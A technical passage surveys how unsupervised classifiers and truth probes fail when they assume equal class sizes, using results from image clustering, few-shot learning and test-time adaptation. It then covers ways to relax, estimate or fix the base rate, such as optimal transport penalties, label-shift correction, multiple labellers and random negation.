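One variant of bootstrapping brings back the assumption that the classes are equal in size. From 512 statements, it keeps the 64 "true" and the 64 "false" predictions in which the model is most confident. If 90 per cent of the statements are true, only about 51 are false, so at least 13 of the 64 "false" examples must be wrong. If 99 per cent are true, at least 59 must be wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this selection on roughly balanced data. It helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

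Balanced data didn't always prevent failure. Shrivastava and colleagues also trained models on much larger sets from GSM8K and Alpaca, with new labels generated between training steps. Training with correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points compared with the smaller sets. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing or collapsed to an accuracy of about 50 to 55 per cent within two passes over the data, and the rest gained less than with correct labels. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed avoided the collapse, but the additional data then brought no gain.

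The class proportions in a model's labels can also be wrong when the data are balanced. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), a language model labelled texts from datasets with equal classes. Its labels were nearly balanced on IMDB and AG News, but on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Yahoo Answers its most frequent label appeared about twice as often as its least frequent one. The paper's training method performed well when the largest class had ten times as many examples as the smallest, but the method uses some correct labels, so the result may not carry over to label-free methods.

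## How do balance constraints perform on unbalanced image data?

Image collections come with labels that researchers can hide during training and use afterwards. Because the researchers know the true class proportions, they can change them while keeping the images, network and training method the same, and measure how much assuming equal classes harms performance. This is harder with truth probes, because a skewed dataset may also be smaller or easier to classify by an irrelevant feature.

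### Four methods with the same preference

Methods that learn good features from ImageNet without labels often learn worse ones from image collections whose classes differ greatly in size. Assran and colleagues explain this by showing that SimCLR, VICReg, SwAV and Masked Siamese Networks (MSN) are related to K-means.

K-means chooses clusters that minimize the sum of squared distances between each point and its cluster's mean. For a given distance between two classes, separating them lowers this sum most when the classes are equal in size, just as a feature has the most variance when it divides the data evenly.

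The relation to K-means is easiest to see in SwAV, which fixes the cluster sizes by Sinkhorn balancing, and in MSN, which rewards marginal entropy. The K-means objective can also be written without cluster means, because the sum of squared distances from a cluster's points to their mean equals the sum of squared distances between all ordered pairs of those points, divided by twice the cluster's size. VICReg has no clusters, but it minimises the squared distance between two views of the same image, so it can behave like K-means. SimCLR pulls two views of an image together and pushes them away from the other images in the batch. It is on the list because earlier work showed that its loss is equivalent to VICReg's under certain conditions.

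### Batches with only a few classes

To test the effect of this preference, Assran and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet with either balanced or skewed batches. Balanced batches contained equal numbers of images from 960 of the 1,000 classes. Skewed batches contained images from only eight classes for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN. Each image was equally likely to appear in either case, so only the make-up of the batches differed.

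The table shows how many percentage points the skewed batches added or cost when the networks' features were later used for other tasks.

| Method | ImageNet objects | Plant and animal species | Scenes | Counting objects | Judging distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −5.2 | −4.3 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −4.6 | −6.4 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
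| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | +0.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The last two methods, MAE and data2vec, don't compare the images in a batch. MAE learns by reconstructing pixels. Data2vec, like the first three methods, trains a network to produce matching embeddings, but it relies on its architecture and careful settings to prevent collapse. Skewed batches had almost no effect on either, which suggests that the balance constraints caused the damage, not the skewed batches alone.

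The skewed batches harmed recognition of objects and species most, and slightly improved distance judgements. An MSN batch with two classes holds about 512 images of each, but the marginal-entropy term rewards the network for using all its clusters equally. Object class can only divide such a batch in two, so the network has to separate images of the same class by other features. Assran and colleagues generated pictures from individual MSN clusters to see what each encoded. Pictures from one cluster tended to show the same kind of object after training on balanced batches, but to share a shape, pose or texture after training on skewed ones.

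### A power law instead of equal clusters

Assran and colleagues then changed the assumption with PMSN, an extension of MSN. PMSN replaces the reward for marginal entropy with a penalty on KL(p̄ ‖ q), the divergence of the batch marginal p̄ from a chosen distribution q, as Gomes and colleagues had done for clustering. PMSN uses a power law for q, in which the share of cluster k is proportional to 1/k^τ. The shares are equal at τ = 0 and become less equal as τ increases.

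The first test used grey photographs from CIFAR10 with a handwritten digit pasted into the corner. The ten kinds of photographed object were equally common, but the digits followed a power law with τ = 0.5, so the most common digit appeared about three times as often as the rarest. With a uniform prior, the network ignored the digits, and the images it placed closest together had different digits. With a matching power-law prior, neighbouring images had the same digit. This moderate skew was enough to make the network discard a feature plainly visible in every image. The evidence consists of example images, without a measured error rate.

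The larger test used iNaturalist, which has about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some of which appear far more often than others. The table shows how the features performed on five tasks, in per cent. The power law has τ = 0.25.

| Pretraining data | Prior | Species | CIFAR100 objects | Scenes | Counting objects | Judging distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Uniform | 29.1 | 59.4 | 36.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
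| iNaturalist | True proportions | 32.1 | 60.3 | 38.3 | 71.5 | 59.1 |
| iNaturalist | Power law | 30.1 | 60.1 | 37.7 | 71.1 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet | Uniform | 41.9 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
| ImageNet | Power law | 22.0 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

On iNaturalist, using the true class proportions improved every result by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and assuming a power law gave part of this gain without requiring the true proportions. On ImageNet, which is nearly balanced, assuming the same power law lowered results on the three recognition tasks by 16 to 20 points. Wrongly assuming unequal classes was therefore much more harmful than wrongly assuming equal ones, although the networks used on the two datasets also differed in size.

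The loss of 20 points probably occurred because the prior changed which features the network learned. Forced mislabelling can't easily explain a loss that large. For 1,000 clusters, the total variation distance between this power law and equal shares is only about 0.10, so matching the power law would require moving about a tenth of the images. The better results on distance fit a change in features, since skewed batches had also improved results on distance while harming recognition.

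### Few-shot benchmarks with equal classes built in

In few-shot learning, a classifier receives a few labelled images for each new class and must then classify a set of unlabelled images, called the query set. Inductive methods classify each query image separately, while transductive methods classify the whole set together and so can impose a balance constraint. Transductive methods had been beating inductive ones by up to 10 percentage points on the standard benchmarks, where every class had the same number of query images.

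In *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with class proportions drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Each query set had 75 images from five classes, and each class averaged 15 images with a standard deviation of about nine.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent on mini-ImageNet, averaged over 10,000 query sets. The change from balanced query sets is in brackets.

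| Method | Balance constraint | 1 labelled image per class | 5 per class | 20 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | None, inductive | 63.0 | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| Entropy-min | None, transductive | 58.5 (−5.1) | 74.8 (−7.3) | 79.3 (−7.9) |
| PT-MAP | Equal class totals | 60.1 (−16.8) | 67.1 (−18.2) | 70.4 (−17.4) |
| TIM, reweighted | Marginal entropy | 67.3 (−4.5) | 79.8 (−4.1) | 84.2 (−3.7) |
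| α-TIM | Marginal α-entropy | 67.4 | 82.5 | 87.9 |

PT-MAP, which had held the best published results, uses Sinkhorn balancing to give each class the same total. Its losses are close to what the accuracy ceiling for equipartition predicts. For these random proportions, the average total variation distance from equal shares is about 0.24, so a method that puts exactly 15 images in each class can label at most 76 per cent correctly. PT-MAP's soft assignments could exceed this ceiling, but its accuracy was 74.0 per cent or lower in all the settings that Veilleux and colleagues tested. Additional labelled images raised its accuracy, but on mini-ImageNet it still scored about 17 to 18 points lower than on balanced query sets, because the extra labels don't relax the constraint.

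TIM maximises marginal entropy, weighted by λ, while minimising conditional entropy and fitting the labelled images. With its original λ, it also lost about 18 points. Lowering λ reduced the drop to about 4 points, but removing the marginal-entropy term made the results even worse, so a weak pull towards equal classes helped even though the classes were unequal. Veilleux and colleagues chose the new λ using labelled validation tasks with random class proportions, which a label-free method wouldn't have.

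### Softening the entropy term

Veilleux and colleagues' own method, α-TIM, replaces both entropies in TIM with the α-entropy,

H_α(p) = (1 − Σₖ pₖ^α) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. It is still highest when the classes are equal in size, but with a large α it is flatter around that point and falls steeply only when nearly all images are assigned to one class. The classifier can therefore move away from an even split with little penalty, while predicting the same class for every image is still penalized heavily.

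α-TIM did better than reweighted TIM with the same amount of tuning, and by more when there were more labelled images. It was also less sensitive to a badly chosen setting: a poor value of λ could ruin TIM, while a poor value of α did limited harm. When Veilleux and colleagues tuned α on balanced tasks, the best value was close to 1, so the advantage depends on tuning for unequal classes.

The softening is weaker with two classes than with five. The next table gives the entropy lost by each split as a percentage of the entropy lost in a complete collapse. It covers only the balance term, although α-TIM also changes the conditional entropy.

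| Class shares | Ordinary entropy | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% | 13.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 70 and 30% | 11.9 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| 90 and 10% | 53.1 | 64.0 | 56.3 | 47.0 |

For five classes, α = 5 nearly removes the penalty on a moderately uneven split. For two classes, α = 5 changes the penalty little, and α = 2 penalises uneven splits more heavily relative to collapse. At α = 2, the entropy of a yes/no split is 2q(1 − q), or twice the variance of the verdicts, where q is the share of "yes" verdicts. A truth classifier would need a much larger α to tolerate a base rate of 0.9, and no published test shows how well it would then avoid collapse.

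### Adapting a trained model to new images

A balance constraint can also help a model that already knows the classes. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduced SHOT, which adapts a classifier trained on labelled images of one kind, such as drawings, to unlabelled images of another, such as photographs. SHOT keeps the network's last layer fixed, so that each output retains its meaning, and trains the earlier layers to make predictions with low conditional entropy and high marginal entropy. It also trains on labels derived from clusters of the new images.

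The model's accuracy on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, was 60.2 per cent before adaptation. Minimising conditional entropy alone reduced this to 55.5 per cent, while adding marginal entropy raised it to 70.5. On VisDA-C, which has twelve classes, minimising conditional entropy alone raised accuracy from 46.6 to 63.3 per cent, and adding marginal entropy raised it to 80.4.

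Liang and colleagues recognised that SHOT's marginal-entropy term encourages the classifier to predict all classes equally often. When the new images came from only 25 of the 65 classes, they dropped the term and discarded very small clusters. Using pseudo-labels, SHOT reached 79.3 per cent accuracy, up from 62.8 per cent before adaptation. But they knew that classes were missing, and a user with only unlabelled images might not know whether to keep the term.

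More recent methods adapt continuously to a stream of images, which makes collapse more likely because each update affects later predictions. *ZeroSiam* adds that the risk is greater when the initial model is weak, because its errors make entropy minimisation less reliable. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, address the risk of collapse with SCALAR. A slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, supplies the model's training labels. SCALAR stores the teacher's latest 1,024 predictions, applies Sinkhorn balancing to them, and trains the model on both the balanced labels and the original ones.

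Their skewed test streams contained corrupted ImageNet photographs in 15 segments, one for each type of corruption. Each segment had 100 images from each of 50 common classes and one image from each of the other 950, and the common classes changed from segment to segment. The table gives the average error in per cent over three runs. At higher speeds, the model and the teacher change more with each update.

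| Adaptation speed | No balancing | Balancing to equal classes | Balancing to true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8 | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| Medium | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Low | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 |

At high speed, two of the three runs without balancing collapsed. Balancing to equal classes, the wrong prior for this data, prevented collapse almost as well as balancing to the true proportions. At low speed, where the model was already stable, balancing to equal classes added 1.6 points of error. The wrong prior explains only part of this increase, because balancing to the true proportions also added 0.7 points, though that is within the variation between runs.

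Strict equipartition would have done far worse. The 50 common classes made up 84 per cent of each segment but would have received only 5 per cent of the labels, so at least 79 per cent of all labels would have been wrong. SCALAR avoids this because its balanced labels are soft, it still uses the original labels, and the model's final predictions need not meet any class total. It balances the classes to counteract the model's tendency to predict fewer and fewer of them, and Amar and Lindenbaum don't present equal class sizes as an estimate of the true proportions.

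### When classes arrive one at a time

A stream can be balanced overall and still contain long runs of one class, as a video does. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tests the extreme case, in which the ratio between the most and least likely classes at a given moment is infinite. It reports that accuracy still improves robustly with SAR, a method that adapts only to images with reliable predictions and favours solutions that are stable under small changes to the weights.

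*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) compares six adaptation methods on compressed models as the order of the images changes from random to nearly sorted by class. No method's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points. The largest drop, from 48.7 to 47.2 per cent, put that method just below the unadapted model at 47.6. Sorted streams therefore don't cause problems for adaptation in general, and there is little reason to expect a method to fail on them if it doesn't depend on the class proportions of each batch.

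Some methods intervene only when they detect a collapse. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes OriTTA, which stores one image for each class the model has predicted and regularly reclassifies them. If the new predictions concentrate on a few classes, OriTTA restores the original weights. Because the stored images represent different predicted classes, a long run of one class in the stream doesn't by itself trigger a reset.

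Vision-language models such as CLIP can also use a text description of each class. Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, tested methods that adapt these models on batches containing one to four classes, all classes, and several ranges in between. They also used streams in which the classes arrived one after another. Every earlier batch method they compared lost significant accuracy in at least one scenario. Clustering methods tend towards classes of equal size, for the same reason K-means does. Some counter this by penalizing the number of classes in use, but Zanella and colleagues found that these methods were then strongly biased towards batches with few classes.

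Their own method, StatA, keeps each class close to its text description unless enough images support a change. If the method assigns n images to a class, the new class mean is

[n × (mean of the images) + (text description)] / (n + 1).

StatA keeps a class with no images at the position given by its text, so it does not need to assign images to that class. When a class has one image, the text and the image have equal weight, and when it has nine, the text has a tenth of the total weight. StatA improved on the unadapted model across the tested scenarios.

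Correcting a model's existing bias requires knowing whether an imbalance comes from the model or the data. *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the α-entropy to CLIP, which was trained on web data with very unequal classes. The method gives each class its own α, based on a bias estimated from the incoming images. If one class is common in the stream, the method could treat its frequency as bias, as batch calibration does.

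*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on the class balance of the test stream. Its model was trained on CIFAR10 with unequal class sizes. Correcting for the training proportions worked best when the test classes were roughly equal in size, but when they remained unequal, it was better to assume a uniform prior and leave the model's preference for common classes in place.

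### From many classes to two

The preference for even splits should also apply to truth labelling. K-means has this preference for any number of clusters, and the CIFAR10 experiment with pasted digits resembles a truth probe that sorts statements by an evenly distributed topic instead of an unevenly distributed answer. The difference between strict and soft constraints should apply too, since strict balance limits a yes/no classifier to 60 per cent accuracy at a base rate of 0.9, which is even lower than PT-MAP's ceiling.

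In the experiment with two classes per batch, the batches were harmful because the network had many more clusters than each batch had classes. For a yes/no classifier, a batch with equal numbers of both classes is ideal, and the equivalent harmful batch is one in which nearly all the answers are the same.

The power law also helps little when there are only two classes. It is reasonable to expect a few common species and many rare ones when there are thousands, and any cluster can become a large one. But for two classes, τ = 0.25 gives shares of 54 and 46 per cent and a 90–10 split needs τ = 3.2, so choosing τ is just another way of choosing the base rate.

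The few-shot and adaptation results probably understate the risk for truth probes. Those methods use labelled examples, a trained last layer or text descriptions to define each class, which helps prevent them from splitting the data by an irrelevant feature. A truth probe trained without labels has no such information.

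## Can the ratio be relaxed, estimated or fixed by design?

If a method assumes that classes are equal in size, one can loosen that constraint so the data can override it, estimate the true ratio, or build a dataset whose ratio is known in advance. Each option requires something more, usually a new assumption or some labels.

### Replacing class totals with a penalty

Sinkhorn balancing gives every class exactly the same total. Unbalanced optimal transport allows other totals but charges for them. Zhang, Ren and He (2024), in *P²OT*, use it to cluster images whose classes differ greatly in size. They choose the labels that minimise

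Σᵢ Σₖ Qᵢₖ (−log pᵢₖ) + κ KL(q ‖ U),

where Qᵢₖ is the share of the data that consists of input i with label k, q is the resulting list of class shares, U gives every class the same share, and κ is the weight of the penalty. The algorithm is almost the same as Sinkhorn's. It raises each column's scaling factor to the power κ/(κ + ε), where ε is the weight of the entropy term that softens the labels. A power of 1 enforces equal totals and a power of 0 ignores them. Zhang and colleagues set κ to 1 and ε to 0.1, which gives a power of 0.91.

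With two classes and nearly hard labels, a statement gets the label "true" if its log-odds exceed

κ log(q / (1 − q)),

where q is now the share of statements labelled "true". In the earlier example with log-odds of 3, 2, 1.5 and −1, equal totals forced the third statement to be "false". With κ = 1 and three statements labelled "true", the cut-off is log 3 = 1.10, so the third statement stays "true". At a base rate of 0.9 the cut-off is 2.2, and the correct labels survive if the classifier gives every "yes" question a probability above 0.9.

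Zhang and colleagues' penalty still favours classes of equal size, as a marginal-entropy term does, but they apply it when computing labels instead of adding it to the network's loss.

Loosening the constraint also brings back the risk of collapse. Suppose a network gives every text log-odds of 4 in favour of "true". Equal totals would still label half of the texts "false", which pushes the network away from its constant answer. The penalty with κ = 1 would label only 1.8 per cent "false", and only 0.1 per cent at log-odds of 7, so the correction weakens as the collapsed network becomes more confident. Complete collapse incurs a penalty of κ log K, which is 4.6κ for 100 classes but only 0.69κ for two, so the penalty protects a yes/no classifier less than one with many classes.

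### Labelling the most confident examples first

Early in training, most of the network's predictions are poor. P²OT, short for progressive partial optimal transport, therefore labels only a fraction ρ of the data at first. It adds an extra class that accepts the remaining 1 − ρ at no cost, so the inputs that are expensive to label go there. The fraction grows according to

ρ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) exp(−5(1 − t/T)²),

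where t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and ρ₀ is 0.1.

Labelling only part of the data can delay the errors that a wrong ratio forces. If 90 per cent of the answers are "yes", the algorithm can assign equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels without error until it has labelled 20 per cent of the data. The schedule passes 20 per cent about a third of the way through training. Stopping there would avoid forced errors, but choosing that point requires knowing the base rate. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that ρ may not need to rise all the way to 1, because the quality of the weighted labels levelled off at around ρ = 0.15.

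The next table shows their comparison on three image collections with 100, 200 and 500 classes. The largest class in each has 100, 13 and 111 times as many images as the smallest, respectively. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over classes so that each class counts equally.

| Class totals | Share of data labelled | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-R | iNature500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All | 28.2 | 18.2 | 24.1 |
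| Equal | Growing | 33.4 | 22.2 | 28.5 |
| Penalty | All | 35.9 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Penalty | Growing (P²OT) | 38.2 | 25.9 | 32.2 |
| Upper limit only | Growing | 3.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 |

Replacing equal totals with the penalty added 2.6 to 7.7 points when the algorithm labelled all the data, and 3.7 to 4.8 points when the labelled share grew. On CIFAR100, the full method improved results for classes of every size, but the largest 30 per cent of classes gained 10.1 points and the smallest 30 per cent only 2.9.

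The last row shows the collapse that a looser constraint allows. *Sinkhorn Label Allocation* only sets an upper limit on the size of each class, which worked well when some images were already labelled. Without any labelled images, the limit has no effect early in training, because all the images the algorithm labels at that stage fit into one class. The algorithm then assigns them all to that class, and the network learns to do the same.

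P²OT's advantage over existing methods with a marginal-entropy term was sometimes small. SCAN, which has such a term, reached 37.2 per cent on CIFAR100 and 26.2 per cent on a collection of 1,000 species, where P²OT reached 26.7. Assuming equal classes also still worked better when the classes were equal. On a balanced version of CIFAR100, SPICE, which selects the same number of confident images for each class, reached 68.0 per cent and P²OT 61.9. SPICE needed much more training and carefully chosen settings to reach this, and it fell to 6.7 per cent on the unbalanced version.

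A follow-up, *SP²OT* (Zhang, Ren and He, 2024), adds a term that encourages similar images to have similar labels. It keeps the penalty that favours equal-sized classes, which its developers call crucial for preventing collapse. All these experiments have at least 100 classes, so they provide little evidence about a truth classifier, for which complete collapse incurs a much smaller penalty.

### Why unlabelled data don't reveal the base rate

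An estimate of the base rate may be the wrong target for the share of "yes" verdicts, because that share also depends on the classifier's errors. If a classifier answers "yes" to 27 per cent of a set of questions, the correct answer may be "yes" for a larger or smaller share of them.

| "Yes" questions it answers "yes" (%) | "No" questions it answers "yes" (%) | Base rate that would produce 27% (%) |
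|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 27 |
| 90 | 0 | 30 |
| 60 | 5 | 40 |
| 90 | 20 | 10 |

Without labels, one can't tell which row applies. More unlabelled questions would make the 27 per cent figure more precise but wouldn't reveal the error rates. Finding two clear clusters in the activations wouldn't reveal them either, because the cluster sizes give the base rate only if the clusters correspond to the two answers. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call the task impossible without assumptions about how the new data differ from data with known labels.

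### Correcting a predicted share

They assume label shift, meaning that the class proportions may change but the examples within each class look the same. For instance, an epidemic increases the number of flu patients but doesn't change their symptoms. A fixed classifier's error rates within each class therefore stay the same, so one can measure them on labelled data and apply them to the new data.

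Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to 90 per cent of the "yes" questions and 20 per cent of the "no" questions in a labelled dataset. On 1,000 new questions, it answers "yes" to 27 per cent. If π is the new base rate, then

0.27 = 0.90π + 0.20(1 − π),

π = (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.10.

The true share is about 10 per cent, and most of the "yes" verdicts are wrong. Lipton and colleagues do the same for any number of classes. They put the error rates in a confusion matrix and multiply its inverse by the predicted shares.

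The estimate becomes less precise as the classifier gets worse at telling "yes" questions from "no" questions. Dividing by 0.70 turns a sampling error of 1.4 percentage points in the predicted share into an error of 2.0 points in the base rate. If the classifier answered "yes" to 60 per cent of the "yes" questions and 40 per cent of the "no" questions, the divisor would be 0.20 and the error about 8 points. If it answered "yes" equally often to both kinds of question, the matrix would have no inverse and the method would fail.

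A change in the error rates does more harm, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the bias it causes. If the classifier now answers "yes" to 25 per cent of the "no" questions, the true base rate is only 3 per cent, but the formula still gives 10 per cent.

One can correct the classifier with an estimate of the base rate. If half of the answers in the labelled data were "yes" and the new share is 10 per cent, the correction subtracts log 9 = 2.2 from the classifier's log-odds, which raises the cut-off on its original probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier on the labelled data, multiplying the loss on "yes" examples by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the loss on "no" examples by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. They recommend first testing whether the class proportions have changed, since an unnecessary correction can make the classifier worse. If nothing is known about future proportions,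 they advise collecting a labelled dataset with equal classes.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) estimates the base rate from the classifier's probabilities. The method is a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden labels and estimating the quantities that depend on them. It starts from the base rate in the labelled data, adjusts every probability to the current estimate of the base rate, takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate, and repeats. Lipton and colleagues list the paper among the forerunners of their work.

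Suppose a classifier trained on equal classes returns either 0.9 or 0.1, and both probabilities are accurate for such data. On new data with a base rate of 10 per cent, it returns 0.9 for 18 per cent of the questions. Successive estimates of the base rate are 50, 24, 16, 13 and 12 per cent, converging to 10.

This works only if the probabilities were accurate on the labelled data. A truth probe trained without labels doesn't provide accurate probabilities, because they depend on the length of its weight vector and its cut-off already reflects an assumed base rate.

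Both methods therefore need some labels. If nobody can label the task itself, the labels have to come from an easier task, and the probe's error rates may not carry over to the harder one. For example, the easy-task probe of Canavan and colleagues did poorly on bash commands with the smaller model.

### Two datasets with different ratios

*On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier from Only Unlabeled Data* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a single unlabelled dataset isn't enough for an unbiased estimate of an arbitrary classifier's error, but that two are enough if their base rates are known and different.

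A simple average shows why the second dataset helps. Suppose 80 per cent of the answers in dataset A are "yes" and 30 per cent in dataset B, and the average value of some feature is 0.66 in A and 0.36 in B. If the feature averages m₁ on "yes" questions and m₀ on "no" questions in both datasets, then

0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ = 0.66 and 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀ = 0.36,

which gives m₁ = 0.78 and m₀ = 0.18. In general, the difference between the datasets' averages is the difference between the classes' averages multiplied by the difference in base rates, here 0.5. For a truth probe, subtracting the average activation of B from that of A would thus give the direction from "no" to "yes", including its sign, even if one knew only that A had the higher base rate.

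The two datasets must differ only in their ratio. Solutions from a strong and a weak language model, for example, would not meet this condition. Even if the strong model is right more often, the models would also write differently, and the subtraction can't separate style from correctness.

### Several imperfect labellers

If three or more labellers answer the same questions, their agreement is informative about their errors. The classic model of Dawid and Skene (1979) assumes that labellers' errors are independent of one another once the correct answer is fixed. Two labellers then agree more often than chance only because both respond to the correct answer.

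For yes/no questions, the base rate follows from a short calculation. Let C₁₂, C₁₃ and C₂₃ be the covariances between the labellers' verdicts, coded as 1 and 0, and let T be the average product of all three verdicts' deviations from their means. If every labeller does better than chance, the error rates cancel and

T / √(C₁₂ C₁₃ C₂₃) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)).

Suppose three labellers each answer "yes" to 18 per cent of the questions, each covariance is 0.0576 and T is 0.0369. The left side is then 2.67, so π is 0.10. Without checking any answers, we can then calculate that each labeller is right 90 per cent of the time.

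This calculation fails when labellers share errors. Suppose a further 5 per cent of the questions concern popular misconceptions, so that the correct answer is "no" but each labeller says "yes" with the same 90 per cent probability as for real "yes" questions. The verdicts on these questions look the same as those on real "yes" questions, so the estimate is 15 per cent. Language models trained on similar texts could easily share such misconceptions. Probes that read the same activations can share a distractor, so training many of them doesn't provide independent labellers.

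*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens the independence assumption for social science research in which language models label texts and researchers then analyse the labels statistically. The method requires the labellers' errors to be independent only among texts with the same correct label and the same observed features, such as difficulty or the text's numerical representation. All the labellers may therefore make more errors on long or ambiguous texts, as long as the features capture what makes those texts hard.

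To make the independence assumption more plausible, Egami and Shin suggest using language models from different families and choosing each model's prompt at random. With more than three labellers, the assumption also has testable consequences. Egami and Shin report that the method performed well in a validation study where independence held only approximately.

Observed features don't fully solve the problem of misconceptions. Suppose the features identify all questions about medical myths, but every labeller is wrong about most of them. Swapping the inferred "yes" and "no" answers throughout this group explains the labellers' verdicts equally well, and assuming that labellers do better than chance then leads to the wrong choice between the two versions.

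A more cautious approach is to estimate a range for the true share. Egami and Shin cite work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) that allows any dependence between the labellers' errors and uses outside information about the labellers' accuracy to bound the true share. Such a range would suit a variance hinge, whose target sets a range of accepted shares.

### One correct and one incorrect answer

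Researchers can also avoid estimating the ratio by building a dataset in which it is known. Canavan and colleagues, for example, kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem, so exactly half of the solutions are correct. This fixes the base rate of the question "Is this solution correct?", whereas contrast pairs fix only the share of true completions. But choosing the solutions requires knowing which are correct.

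A generator known to make errors can supply incorrect solutions without labels. Suppose a language model solves a fraction r of the problems correctly, and a program copies each solution and changes a number in the result. Almost all the copies are wrong, so about r/2 of the combined dataset is correct. This share is 47.5 per cent at r = 0.95, which is close to balanced, but only 20 per cent at r = 0.4. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve.

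Spoiling the copies also adds a new distractor. A changed number may contradict the previous line, and a probe can learn to detect this contradiction instead of checking the solution. The contradiction divides the data exactly in half, so no balance constraint would penalize a probe for using it.

### Reversing half of the claims

Negation can balance a dataset without labels or a generator. For each claim, toss a coin and replace the claim with its negation if it comes up heads, so that "Seven is prime" may become "Seven is not prime". Whatever share π of the original claims was true, the expected share after this step is

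½π + ½(1 − π) = ½.

With 1,000 claims, the actual share of true claims is usually within 3 percentage points of one half. After training, reversing the verdicts on the negated claims gives verdicts on the originals.

Equipartition would then no longer force errors. But the reversal adds a second even split, by polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). Suppose 90 per cent of the original claims are true, and compare three features a probe might learn.

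| What the probe detects | Share of "true" verdicts before reversing (%) | Verdicts on the original claims | Accuracy on the original claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the sentence is true | 50 | Correct | 100 |
| Whether the sentence is affirmative | 50 | "True" for every claim | 90 |
| Whether the original claim is true | 90 | Correct for affirmative sentences, reversed for negated ones | 50 |

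The probe in the middle row calls every affirmative sentence true and every negated one false. This satisfies the balance constraint perfectly, yet it is still the constant answer, because converting the verdicts back to the original claims makes every claim "true". Randomly negating claims therefore makes the equal-class assumption correct, but the constraint no longer rules out collapse.

Removing polarity from the activations brings back the original problem. Cluster normalization could remove it by normalizing the affirmative and negated sentences separately. But 90 per cent of the affirmative sentences and only 10 per cent of the negated sentences are true, and the method loses most of the truth signal in clusters this skewed.

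Language models represent truth and polarity together. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) describe two directions in the activations. One separates true from false sentences regardless of polarity, and the other separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated sentences, like the last row of the table. Schouten and Bloem used their eigenvector method to reproduce the finding that truth and polarity share a subspace. In a dataset without negations, the two directions carry the same information, so a probe may learn a mixture of them that fails on negated sentences. Randomly reversing claims could help because it splits the general truth feature evenly, which makes it more salient, while the other feature keeps its uneven split.

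No published experiment seems to have tested reversal as a cure for imbalance. In the closest work, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) trained CCS on matched pairs of harmful and safe statements. In some pairs, one statement negates the other. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No". But the researchers wanted to measure whether a probe is consistent, not to improve the probe, and they did not vary the class proportions.

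One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

p(x⁺)p(x̄⁺) + p(x⁻)p(x̄⁻),

where x and x̄ are the two opposed statements and the signs stand for "Yes" and "No". It is high if the probe accepts or rejects both statements. A probe that only looks for the word "not" would score zero, the best possible value, because it always accepts one statement and rejects the other. Consistency across a negation therefore can't show that a probe has found truth.

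A control experiment gives better evidence. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with a meaningless string, scores got worse for models that had separated harmful from safe statements well. A probe that only detected an extra word should have been unaffected, though a probe that detected "not" itself would also have done worse.

### Resampling with rough labels

Canavan and colleagues propose a different way to balance the training set. They suggest labeling the data roughly with a weak classifier, such as a language model with a plain prompt, then training the probe on equal numbers of examples from each predicted class. They did not test this, and they warn that salient distractors and questions the model can't answer could mislead the weak classifier too.

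Even without such problems, a weak classifier may not balance the data much. The next table gives the share of "yes" questions after resampling if the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

| "Yes" questions before resampling (%) | After resampling, classifier 80% accurate (%) | After resampling, classifier 95% accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 68 | 56 |
| 90 | 83 | 66 |
| 99 | 98 | 92 |

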